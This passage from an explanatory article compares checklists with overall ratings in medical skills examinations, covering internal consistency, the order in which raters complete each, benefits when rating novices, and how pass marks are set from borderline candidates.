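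In the same experiment, items on the error list were only weakly correlated with each other, with an internal consistency of 0.35 compared with 0.79 for the conventional list. Examination designers normally want a high figure, but someone who makes one mistake, such as contaminating a needle, may do everything else well. Dropping items that don't correlate with the rest would make the score more consistent but remove some of the errors that matter most.

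### Ticking first, rating afterwards

An examiner can also complete the checklist and then give an overall rating, which makes her consider each step but leaves her free to fail someone for a single error. In Regehr and colleagues' study, surgeons who did this gave slightly more consistent overall ratings than those who gave only a rating (0.89 compared with 0.85), but the researchers concluded that the checklist had improved neither the reliability nor the validity of the rating. The developers of one translation method, by contrast, claim that marking errors first makes professional raters' scores more reliable.

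Order made little difference to Ma and colleagues' evaluators either. They completed the 10-item checklist first for half the videos and the rating scale first for the other half. About two years later, they repeated only the second assessment of each video, and the new overall ratings closely matched the old ones (coefficient 0.92). These evaluators already knew the checklists well from their training, so they may have had the items in mind even without the form in front of them. Ilgen and colleagues could not resolve the question because the same person completed both scales in 39 of their 45 studies and the studies did not consistently report the order.

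Checklists may help raters more when they are assessing novices. When anaesthesiology teachers watched videos of trainees explaining a medical error, using a checklist raised their odds of correctly identifying an entry-level performance (odds ratio 9.2, 95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The improvement was smaller for junior-level performances (2.7, 1.3 to 5.7), and there was none at higher levels. This may be because beginners' faults are mostly missing steps, which are easy to see with a checklist.

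Some examinations use both methods to set the pass mark. Ma and colleagues describe how Canada's national licensing examination has used examiners' overall judgements to identify borderline candidates, and then used those candidates' checklist scores to set the pass mark. If borderline candidates average 61%, for example, the pass mark could be 61%. The pass mark therefore depends on expert judgement of real performances, but the checklist total still decides who passes. A candidate who lets go of the guidewire and does everything else correctly would score 95% and pass, unless a separate rule made that error an automatic failure.
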